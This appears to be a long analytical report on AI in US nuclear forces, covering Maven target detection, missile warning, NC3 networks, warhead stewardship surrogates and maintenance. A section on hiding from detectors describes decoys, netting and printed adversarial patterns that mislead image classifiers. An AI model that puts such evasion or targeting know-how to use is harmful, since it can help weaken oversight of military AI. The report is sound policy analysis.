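In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war, according to CSIS. But the comparison covers the whole process of choosing and striking conventional targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data, so much of the reduction in staff may come from putting the data in one place, which doesn't make a detector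 more accurate.

Whitworth said that NGA received millions of detections a day. At the Missouri study's pace of 1.2 seconds each, checking two million would take about 670 hours, so people can't look at all of them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that some go out under the "machine-generated GEOINT" label and that software also writes the details on the label. Whitworth's description of the label did not include an error rate, which a reader would need to judge how far to trust the product.

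NGA has begun accrediting models against common standards and had accredited two by May 2025, including one in NGA Maven. A year later it was finishing a wider AI framework. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), Bredenkamp promises that people will stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" and will supply the context that software lacks. For example, a detector might find six launchers on a road, while an analyst would know that a parade is planned for next week. It is unclear from her promise whether identifying a launcher counts as one of the decisions that matter most.

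The use of Maven to find nuclear forces is still an inference. NGA Maven was available to every combatant command, including STRATCOM, by May 2025. But DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that STRATCOM referred questions about Maven Smart System to the Pentagon, which declined to comment. The inference is reasonable because NGA's core work includes warning and targeting, and models like Maven's detect objects such as missile launchers.

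### Hiding from a detector

Engineers can collect millions of pictures of ordinary lorries to train a detector, but pictures of launchers are scarcer. A country may have only a few dozen launchers of one type, and foreign analysts may have seen a new type only at a parade. One remedy is to add computer-generated launchers to pictures of real landscapes and train the detector on the results, but it may then learn quirks that real pictures lack.

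Analysts' corrections can also go back into training, as GATR's developers planned. Whitworth wanted NGA's most experienced people, some with more than 40 years of service, to coach its models. But if the detector and the analysts both miss a launcher hidden by a new kind of camouflage, no correction enters the data and the next version will probably miss others like it.

Camouflage can be as simple as netting or a parking place under a bridge. Radar may penetrate some nets, so a careful opponent uses nets that also scatter radar. Decoys create false alerts. A dummy launcher with the right shape and metal reflectors should trigger both optical and radar detectors. If a country has 20 launchers and 80 convincing dummies, a search that detects them all produces 100 alerts, 80 of them false. Repeated imaging may expose dummies that never move, but their owner can tow them around.

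Someone who understands the detector can design a pattern that misleads it. In 2022 Andrew Du and colleagues printed such patterns and put them on or near cars, and a detector for overhead pictures became much worse at finding the cars. A person would still have seen a car with an odd pattern on it. Misleading a detector that uses spy satellite images would be harder. At half a metre per pixel, the roof of a launcher three metres wide is only six pixels across, which leaves little room for a pattern, and the opponent doesn't know which model NGA is running. Human review is a good defence if people also check some of the tiles that the detector did not flag.

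### Does AI-aided search endanger second-strike forces?

A second-strike force deters an attack because the attacker can't expect to destroy it first. Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly by hiding. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that better sensors are eroding this protection. Machine learning strengthens their case because it can help examine images that there are too few analysts to review. Shanahan considers widespread AI tracking of nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". If one state could reliably locate another's launchers or submarines, the other would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and both could have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

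Repeated passes make a launcher easier to find. A detector that spots a parked launcher on only 60% of passes has about a 97% chance of spotting it at least once in four, if the misses are unrelated. More satellites mean less time between passes, which puts launchers that stay in the open in real danger, but not those in tunnels.

But a disarming attack requires the attacker to locate almost every launcher at the same time. With a 95% chance of locating each of 20 launchers, the chance of locating all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the weapons assigned to each located launcher have a 93% chance of destroying it, the chance of destroying all 20 falls to about 8%, and on average two or three survive. False alerts make the attack harder, because an attacker who fired two weapons at every alert in the first row of the table would need more than 2,000 weapons.

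This calculation assumes that the chance of finding each launcher is independent of the others, which may make the force look safer than it is. Finding one garage that many launchers share, for example, could expose a large part of the force. An attacker with missile defences might also accept a few surviving launchers. States with small arsenals are the most exposed, because they have fewer launchers to find and often less territory to hide them in.

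The defender can respond by building more launchers, digging tunnels, using decoys, jamming radar satellites or moving launchers when no satellite is overhead. It can also put more weapons on submarines, where they can't be tracked with satellite imagery. But launchers that spend more time on the road wear out faster and are harder to guard. Still, AI-aided search of satellite imagery looks much more dangerous to a small force of parked launchers than to submarines or a large force that keeps moving.

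A government may not feel reassured by this, because it can't test its rival's detectors. It knows only public claims, such as the Pentagon's statement, reported by Harper, that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That number doesn't show how well Maven would find hidden nuclear launchers, but cautious planners may assume it could find theirs. They might plan to launch as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, or allow field commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Either step makes a mistaken launch more likely, even if the rival could not have found the launchers.

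The searching side can also fool itself. A leader may hear that software has found 19 of 20 launchers but not hear about the 1,000 false alerts, and so wrongly believe that a disarming strike would work.

Both sides could be safer if they used the same detectors to check compliance with an arms control agreement, which Shanahan lists among AI's possible stabilising uses. Inspectors who count launchers for a treaty can tolerate errors that an attacker can't, because they can ask the other government about a doubtful image and look again next month.

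## What does AI do in missile warning and nuclear communications?

A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground may plan to launch them before the attacking missiles land. It then needs a warning system that recognises an attack within minutes and almost never raises a false alarm. In the United States, fixed-rule software does most of the publicly documented automatic work in ballistic missile warning. The US military uses machine learning in air defence and is developing or planning it for missile tracking.

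### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the timetable, which is not an official document.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
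| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers to a conference call |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander describes the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends it |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and launch land-based missiles |
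| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The satellites can easily follow a missile only while its engines burn, which lasts four to seven minutes. Ground radars can't detect it until it rises above their horizon. The president may therefore hear the response options before any radar data arrives.

The deadline at minute 17 is counted back from when Russian warheads would hit the silo missiles. Sending and checking the order takes about five minutes, and the missiles need about five more to get away. The deadline applies only to those missiles. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start firing at minute 35. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack.

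Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, but at only minutes for missiles launched from submarines. If a missile fired from a submarine near the coast took 12 minutes to arrive, the president would still be deliberating under Blair's timetable when it landed. Blair expects stealthy submarine-launched cruise missiles to escape detection altogether.

### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

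US warning procedures call for two physically different kinds of sensor to detect an attack, a principle known as dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite can register glaring sunlight as a rocket engine, and a radar may register a satellite or debris as a missile. But the sunlight doesn't produce a matching radar echo.

Suppose two kinds of sensor each give ten convincing false alerts a year, each lasting ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, false alerts from both kinds will overlap about once in 260 years. Comparing the sensors does not protect against errors that arise after their data are combined. This happened in 1979, when computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, showed a Soviet attack that satellite data did not confirm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

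An AI program that reads the same data as the warning satellites and radars can repeat their errors, so its agreement is not a third independent confirmation of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million, and an infrared satellite alert is 1,000 times likelier during an attack than at other times. The alert raises the chance to about one in 1,000, and an independent radar alert of the same strength raises it to about 50%. If the president's advisers count the program's agreement as another independent, equally strong alert, they will think the chance is 99.9%. But if the program would also mistake any event that fools both sensors for an attack, its agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 50%.

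The program could still help by detecting something in the infrared data that older software misses. That would make the infrared alert more reliable, but the radar would still have to confirm it.

Hays warns that automation built for speed could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report. This could happen if software merged all the data into one track with one confidence score, and the people on the conference call couldn't see whether any radar had contributed. The temptation to skip corroboration may be greatest for an attack from the south, where coverage is weaker because radars in Texas and Georgia have closed.

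### What fixed rules do and what machine learning does

A 2011 STRATCOM instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute (not the Peter Hays cited above), obtained it through a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026) cautions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that a newer version may have replaced the instruction.

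Detection means picking out a launch from the background. According to Hays, satellite software was automatically recognising the infrared signatures of missiles by the 1970s. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States or its interests. For an ordinary ballistic missile, this is largely a physics calculation, because its speed and position when the engines stop determine roughly where it will land. A hypersonic glide vehicle can turn in flight, so fixed formulas are less useful and machine learning is more attractive. Notification means sending the result to command centres. Mishra and Reiner write that human operators validate the output of the rule-based systems.

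According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them. Regional commands facing short-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning. At their warning sites, an operator must normally take two separate actions to release a report, but a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis.

Most public information about machine learning in ballistic missile warning concerns development work. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Wolfsthal and Stephenson say the military has used narrow AI in early warning for years, so more may be in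 service than officials have described.

### Pathfinder

NORAD's best-documented machine learning tool, Pathfinder, is designed to detect airborne threats. It began as a project called Air Threat Response. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the prototype combined live radar, flight plans, weather data and the positions that aircraft broadcast, and identified which readings came from the same object. Its algorithms also examine radar data that other systems discard as clutter, and US forces in the Middle East later used them to identify drones, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*.

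Pathfinder was in service by early 2021 and could combine data from more than 300 sensors, according to C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021). In one test, its developers replayed data from the day in 2015 when a man landed a gyrocopter in central Washington. No single system had recognised the aircraft at the time, but Pathfinder found it easily. The test is good evidence that the discarded data held useful information, but weaker evidence of how Pathfinder performs on an ordinary day, because the developers knew there was something to find.

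The head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which helped build Pathfinder, said the tool had "cut minutes" from a decision that commanders have about 12 minutes to make. But shortly before it entered service, the officer running the project told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had no metrics to show it made the work faster.

Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as part of the system that detects incoming nuclear weapons. This description makes sense for bombers and cruise missiles, including the ones Blair expects to go undetected. But the published tests involved aircraft and drones, so Pathfinder is not good evidence that machine learning helps to identify ballistic missiles.

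### New satellites and Golden Dome

US missile warning has relied on a few large satellites, which a former STRATCOM commander called "big, fat, juicy targets". The military is adding many smaller satellites in lower orbits. GAO describes laser links as key to passing data between them and down to Earth. More satellites should give crews more views of each launch, but also far more data than they can examine unaided.

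The older satellites have nuclear certification, which means they passed a formal check that they will do exactly what they should, even under attack. Hays writes that the military is deploying newer networks faster than it can settle how to certify them. A warning crew may therefore have to decide how much to trust a report from an uncertified satellite, possibly after an AI program has combined it with certified data.

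In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data on space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the plan as a way to reduce confusion in missile defence. The Defense Innovation Unit's request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival. The unit also asks for confidence scores and a record of the data's sources, which could help a crew see whether two kinds of sensor really agree. The software would have to serve both human analysts and automated command systems.

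Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence programme, would put interceptors in space. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, made 20 agreements with 12 companies for this work in late 2025 and early 2026. It aims to demonstrate a system by 2028. The command says that tracking systems and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", which could mean anything from filtering sensor data to choosing when to fire.

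Missile defence can tolerate more false alarms than nuclear warning can. Firing at a false target may waste an interceptor, whereas a false warning could lead a president to start a nuclear war. If both use the same software, a setting that suits missile defence could be dangerous for nuclear warning.

A hypothetical missile attack also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would let its models help stop hypersonic missiles. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026)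 places the exchange in January and describes an intercontinental missile. Unnamed people on the government's side told both outlets that Amodei said to contact Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence uses.

Michael later discussed the talks on the record. The Republic reports that he described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and recalled Anthropic offering an exception for that case. He objected to relying on exceptions because he couldn't predict every future use. Both sides therefore agree that the scenario came up and that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence, but Amodei's alleged answer remains disputed. The scenario involved shooting down a missile, not retaliating, and none of these reports describes Claude as part of the nuclear warning system.

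### Protecting the network and routing orders

An intrusion detector can learn the normal pattern of traffic on a network and flag anything unusual, such as a maintenance computer contacting a command post at night. Officials describe this mostly as a future use in NC3. At a 2025 conference covered by The War Zone, a Space Force colonel said AI could find cybersecurity trends useful to decision-makers. Hays adds that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents that defend critical military networks on their own.

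But traffic in a nuclear crisis would also be unusual. A detector trained on peacetime traffic might flag backup command posts because they had suddenly become busy. Someone can dismiss the mistake if the detector only raises an alert, but a detector that can also block connections might cut off a commander during the crisis.

Major General Ty Neuman, an Air Force planner, told the same conference that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the country's leaders to its nuclear forces. He said no human operator could judge which of 100 possible paths an enemy had compromised.

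AI routing software would help less with a launch order than with other messages. Blair says the order is half the length of a tweet, and Hays says the military sends it by several paths at once. If each of four independent paths works 80% of the time, the chance that at least one copy arrives is 99.8%. An AI program that picked a single path with a 95% chance of working would do worse. It would be more useful for sensor data and conference calls, which are harder to duplicate. But Hays warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally leave out important decision-makers and so shift authority to whoever is still connected.

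### Would AI give leaders more time?

Warning crews have to assess many launches. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at a Colorado warning base, and says countries at war may fire hundreds in a day. Agahi argues that AI could compare a launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and spot readings from a faulty sensor. Ruling out false alarms sooner would leave crews more attention for real threats.

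The time saved could matter a great deal because much of a missile's half-hour flight goes on establishing that an attack is under way, as a Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline emphasises. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer discussions among more people. Cotton, STRATCOM's former commander, said in 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. If software let crews and staff finish the first steps in Blair's timetable four minutes sooner, the president would have 11 minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, so the extra minutes might also allow someone who disagrees to take part.

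However, AI can't make a radar detect missiles beyond the horizon. All four extra minutes would come before minute 10, when the first radar might report. The president could use them to gather advisers and hear the options, but would still have data from only one kind of sensor. A high confidence score from an AI program could then tempt the president not to wait for the radar.

Planners might also use the extra minutes to add options for a quick launch. When the United States built its early warning radars around 1960, they gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. The National Security Archive says this warning created a rudimentary option to launch on warning, which satellites made more robust in the early 1970s. Officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan wrote such options into the war plans, according to a National Security Archive (2019) collection of declassified documents. Better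 warning gave leaders more time, but it also gave them an option they could use only if they decided quickly.

AI need not have the same effect. Commanders could keep the deadline at minute 17 and practise using the extra time for discussion. But they could also use faster software to prepare for faster attacks, and Hays lists shorter decision times among the risks of AI.

In 2018 Congress called for a study of other ways to give the president more time to decide, which became Chambers, Warden and colleagues' *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. One option that follows from Blair's timetable is to rely on submarines for retaliation and stop planning to launch the silo missiles before warheads hit them. This could give a president hours, whereas AI might save a few minutes. But a real attack would destroy many of the silo missiles.

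### Testing for an attack that has never happened

Engineers have plenty of data on missile launches from tests, space flights and conventional wars, but none on a nuclear missile attack against the United States. A program that always answered "this is not a nuclear attack on the United States" would have been right every time so far. Without real examples, engineers would have to train a model on simulations, as they would for enemy missile defences. Agahi writes that a model may recognise a launch correctly but lack the political context to judge whether it is a threat.

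Showing that false alarms are rare enough would also take a very long time. If a system runs for ten years without falsely reporting an attack, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its average rate is below about one false report every three years. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a century, the system would have to run for 300 years without a false report. Strictly speaking, the test would have to start again whenever the model was retrained.

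Replaying old recordings can speed up the test, as with Pathfinder, but the recordings contain only unusual events that have already happened. Engineers can also run a new model alongside the existing system for years without letting it affect any warning. This would reveal many false alarms, but it couldn't show whether the model would miss an attack.

Cotton has called for research on unexpected behaviour in AI models and on errors that spread from one system to another. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Software that looks for faulty sensors would be a safer first use, because sensors break often enough for engineers to check the software's accuracy.

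## How is AI used to maintain warheads and missiles?

Many parts of a bomber fail often enough, as sensors do, for engineers to check a program's fault predictions against actual failures, but nuclear warheads do not. The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992, and has since assessed its warheads by inspecting them, testing their parts and simulating the rest on computers.

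### Checking a warhead without exploding it

This work is called stockpile stewardship. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency of the Department of Energy, runs it with three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia designs most of the non-nuclear parts, such as those that arm and fire the warheads.

Each year NNSA withdraws a few warheads of each type from service. Technicians take them apart, inspect the pieces and send some for further tests. They should soon find a defect that affects many warheads, but could miss a rare one for years. Suppose they take apart 11 warheads of one type a year. If a defect affects 10% of a large stockpile, the chance of finding it within two years is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 20%, and reaching 90% would take 21 years.

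Scientists also run experiments without a nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos, giant X-ray machines film mock warhead materials as they implode, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Physicists compare the results with their simulations, which also draw on data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests.

The three laboratory directors report every year on whether the warheads are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs a nuclear test to be sure. This yearly assessment is separate from certification, which is the approval of a new or altered warhead, but both rely on the same kinds of evidence.

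One common measure divides a component's margin by the uncertainty about it. If a part must deliver at least 70 units of energy and engineers expect 96, the margin is 26. If their estimate could be wrong by 5, the ratio is about five. A ratio near one would be a serious warning.

### Scans, ageing and manufacturing

Technicians can X-ray a part from many angles and combine the images into a three-dimensional scan. A machine learning model can then flag cracks or gaps in the scan. Real examples of defects are scarce, so engineers can train the model on scans of good parts with artificial defects added, or train it on good parts alone and have it flag anything unusual. The second method can catch defects that nobody anticipated, but it also flags harmless differences.

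Faster scanning could let technicians inspect more warheads. If they scanned 100 a year without taking them apart, they would have a 63% chance in the first year of finding a defect that affects 1% of warheads, compared with about 10% if they dismantled 11. This assumes that the defect is visible in a scan.

Predicting how warhead materials will age is difficult. Radioactive decay slowly damages plutonium, plastics harden and explosives can change chemically. A model can learn the trend from parts of different ages, but there is no data from parts older than the oldest warheads, so forecasting how those warheads will age over the next 20 years requires extrapolation. Engineers can heat samples to age them faster, but heat may cause changes that would never happen in storage.

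The Department of Energy's published list of national challenges for AI includes several parts of this work. The department plans to use AI to detect anomalies while materials are being made and correct the process immediately. It expects this to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing", meaning the tests that show a material is fit for use. But those tests are also a good way to find anomalies the detector has missed. The department also plans AI tools for evaluating the stockpile, with weapons experts remaining responsible for the most important technical judgements. These plans don't show that machine learning already helps decide which warheads pass.

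A safer plan is to have AI search the department's archive of old weapons tests, some of which survives only in handwritten notes and on film. If a model finds a forgotten measurement, a physicist can check it against the original record.

### How a simulation surrogate works

A detailed physics simulation can take hours or days even on a supercomputer. Weapons scientists need to run it many times to learn what happens if a part is slightly thicker, older or hotter. They can do this with a surrogate, the kind of fast learned approximation that could also help planners choose aim points. Engineers build one in four steps:

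1. They choose which inputs to vary, such as a part's age and thickness, and set a range for each.
2. They run the full simulation for perhaps 1,000 combinations of inputs. If each run takes ten hours and the computer can handle 50 at once, this takes about eight days.
3. They fit a machine learning model to the results, so that it predicts the simulation's output from its inputs.
4. They query the model. At a thousandth of a second per answer, a million combinations take 17 minutes. The full simulation would need about 23 years.

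A surrogate can fail on unfamiliar cases. Suppose engineers run the simulation for parts up to 30 years old and find that the energy output follows the formula 100 − age²/100. They then want to estimate the output of a 40-year-old part.

| Age of the part | Full simulation | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 | 100 |
| 10 years | 99 | 99 |
| 20 years | 96 | 96 |
| 30 years | 91 | 91 |
| 40 years | 60 | 84 |

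In this example, a crack opens at 35 years and cuts the output to 60, below the required 70. The surrogate was trained on runs without cracks, so it predicts 84, and the part appears to have a comfortable margin. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) calls this "brittle failure". Jill Hruby is a former director of Sandia who later led NNSA.

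Laboratories have several ways to measure a surrogate's uncertainty. They can hold back some runs of the full simulation and see how well the surrogate predicts them. They can also train 20 surrogates on different samples of the runs and treat wide disagreement as a warning. Some statistical methods give each prediction an error range that widens with distance from the nearest run.

None of these methods would be certain to reveal the crack. The held-back runs also stop at 30 years, and all 20 surrogates might give 84. The error range would widen, but how much depends on an assumption about how smoothly the output changes.

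A better check is to rerun the full simulation for any case that matters. This would reveal the crack if physicists had included cracking in the simulation. If they hadn't, the full simulation would also predict 84, and only an experiment on an old part could show the mistake.

Surrogates therefore do little to reduce the largest uncertainty, which comes from the simulation itself. If the simulation could be wrong by 5 units and the surrogate adds an independent error of 2, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4. A perfect surrogate would reduce that only to 5, so the laboratories would gain more from better data on real parts.

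Livermore has tested this kind of prediction in fusion research. Its scientists later reported in *Science* that, before the December 2022 experiment in which its laser first achieved fusion ignition, they had used a model fitted to simulations and earlier experiments to estimate a better than 70% chance of success. One correct forecast doesn't show that the percentages are accurate, but the scientists could keep comparing forecasts with new fusion experiments, which they can't do for a complete warhead.

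### What the weapons laboratories are doing

The laboratories' AI work now falls largely under the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to double American scientific productivity within a decade. After a year, the mission had 297 research projects across 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Its list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33. These totals cover all of science, including medicine and the electricity grid. Scientific American counted seven of the first 26 challenges as focused on nuclear weapons and national security, some of which concern threats from other countries.

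A week after the launch, NNSA (2025) asked for information on AI that could transform national security work. Its clearest public result is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would experience on the way to its target. The three laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant designed it with AI and supercomputers and made it with 3D printing. In May 2026 scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah.

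According to NNSA (2026), both flights succeeded, and the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. NNSA didn't publish the cost or schedule figures behind the comparison, and it didn't separate the savings due to AI from those due to 3D printing.

Aires Tide is an example of AI-aided design, which can involve a search. Software proposes many designs, a simulation or surrogate scores them, and the software uses the scores to propose better ones. Such a search tends to pick designs that the surrogate scores too high. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true score of 80, and the surrogate's errors are typically about 2 in either direction. The top-scoring design will appear to score more than 86. A test flight can expose this mistake in a flight vehicle, but a warhead designer has no equivalent test of the whole device.

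The software behind Aires Tide was a commercial frontier model that the laboratories run on classified computers with no outside connection. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the model's safeguards were specially configured for national security work, but he does not name the developer. One of the two supercomputers was Venado at Los Alamos, on which OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network.

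Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reports that the Department of Energy is already deploying agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, across its national laboratories. The department also plans to use agents on warheads, though the reported deployment doesn't show that it already does. Its list of challenges describes agents that would set up simulations, design experiments and sort the results for experts, in order to cut weapons development from years to months. The plan covers the design and certification of both nuclear and conventional weapons.

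Williams also wants the laboratories to devise new kinds of nuclear weapon beyond those already planned. The software that NNSA develops to maintain old warheads could therefore help it produce new ones, which would have no record of nuclear tests.

### Claude and the dependence on suppliers

Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 staff in July 2025. Anthropic said this would support research in several fields, including nuclear deterrence, but that doesn't mean anyone used Claude to assess a warhead. In August, NNSA and Anthropic announced a tool to detect people using AI to seek nuclear weapons knowledge for harmful purposes.

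In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Livermore at the time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon formally notified the company on March 5, Fortune (2026) reported.

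The weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so the Pentagon's designation did not settle what they should do. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, found that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using Claude. Trump's order did apply to them, and gave them six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that NNSA said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

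The six months ended in late August, and it is unclear whether Livermore removed Claude, kept it or later restored it. Anthropic remained a partner in Genesis. The Department of Energy listed it among 24 organisations in December 2025, in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that it was one of 11 partners that committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. But a company can give credits to a science programme without supplying a weapons laboratory, so the partnership does not show whether Livermore still uses Claude.

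Another interruption came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models because of cybersecurity concerns. The company said this forced it to withdraw them from all users immediately. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored one widely about two and a half weeks later, and the other only for government-approved organisations.

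A laboratory that uses a model through a company's servers can lose access overnight. A copy on the laboratory's own classified computer would keep running, although the licence could expire and the company could stop providing updates. If the laboratory switched suppliers, engineers would have to test their work again because the new model would make different mistakes. If a model contributed to a warhead's certification, the laboratory should keep a working copy so that someone can repeat the analysis if a question comes up ten years later.

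The laboratories have other suppliers. Google Cloud (2026) describes an early access programme that provides AI tools to all 17 of the department's national laboratories, and OpenAI has committed $200 million to Genesis. Laboratories depend less on AI companies for surrogates, since they can train them on their own simulations. They still need computers, and NNSA has chosen Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build the next two at Los Alamos, both on Nvidia's platform (NNSA, 2026).

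### Missiles, bombers and submarines

Predictive maintenance applies to the machines that carry warheads. Sensors record data such as an engine's vibration and temperature, and a model learns which patterns came before past failures. Mechanics can then replace a part shortly before it is likely to break.

The best evidence concerns the B-1B, a bomber that no longer carries nuclear weapons. General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate in April 2026 that the service was fielding a digital twin of the B-1B to support predictive maintenance. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that engineers update with that machine's records. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026) mentions no such tool for the B-2 or the B-52, which do have nuclear missions. The Air Force uses predictive maintenance on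 many types of aircraft, so it may use it on those bombers too.

Better predictions of failures would solve only part of the B-52's problem. Only 53% of the fleet is available, and spare parts are so short that mechanics recently had to take them from six aircraft to support one mission. They spent 13,800 hours taking parts from other bombers in fiscal year 2025. A year's warning that a part will fail is useful if someone can make a new one in that time, but it is little help if the last manufacturer has closed.

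For land-based missiles, Davis describes 410 risks from ageing parts but no machine learning to predict them. The Minuteman III has been on alert for 55 years, and 98% of the force is ready at any time. The missile's guidance equipment runs constantly and could provide plenty of data. Its rocket motors would provide less, because they sit unused until launch and engineers can fire each one only once. Davis expects a shortage of the equipment needed for test launches.

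The air-launched cruise missile has a similar problem. Gebara (2026) notes in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that the missile entered service in 1982 with a design life of ten years and is now in its 44th year. A model that predicts its condition next year has no data from older missiles of the same type to train on.

Submarines may use predictive maintenance, but this is an inference from how well the method suits their machinery. A worn bearing in a pump can make enough noise to help an enemy find the submarine, so the Navy has a strong reason to replace it early. But a submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so the crew would have to run the model on board or wait until they returned to port to have the data analysed.

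### Is maintenance a low-risk use?

Many writers on nuclear AI consider maintenance one of the safer uses. Mechanics don't have to act within minutes, and a wrong prediction about a bomber's pump usually means an unnecessary repair or a cancelled flight. Williams thinks AI can do good in designing and building warheads, but he reserves the decision to use them for the president. Lin told Scientific American that uses of AI in nuclear work range from benign, such as checking a memo's grammar, to stupid, such as letting it launch weapons. The magazine places Genesis's nuclear plans between the two.

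There is a strong case that using AI to maintain bombers is low-risk, because the model's mistakes come to light. If a model passes a faulty pump on a B-52, the pump breaks and engineers gain a new training example. But a warhead with a faulty part that the model passed goes back on its missile, where it may sit for 20 years, and nobody corrects the model because nobody sees the failure.

Yearly sampling protects against random mistakes much better than against systematic ones. If inspection software misses one defect in five at random, the chance that two years of sampling will find a defect present in 10% of warheads falls only from 90% to 84%. But if the software always misses one type of crack because no training scan contained it, scanning more warheads won't help. Someone would have to examine the parts without the software to find that crack.

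A systematic mistake could also affect every warhead of the same type, and so the war plans that rely on them. In the earlier example of damage expectancy, two weapons with a reliability of 0.9 had a 0.93 chance of destroying the target. If their true reliability were 0.6, the chance would be about 0.74, but planners would still calculate it as 0.93.

If a surrogate instead wrongly predicted that ageing had used up a warhead's margin, NNSA might spend years replacing sound parts. A laboratory director might even advise that the country needed to resume nuclear testing, and a US test could lead other countries to test as well.

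Warhead certification has protections that an aircraft repair schedule lacks. It takes months or years, so experts have time to challenge a result, though few of today's designers have seen a nuclear test. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's warheads. But if both laboratories used the same commercial model to set up simulations and choose which results experts read, they could miss the same problem.

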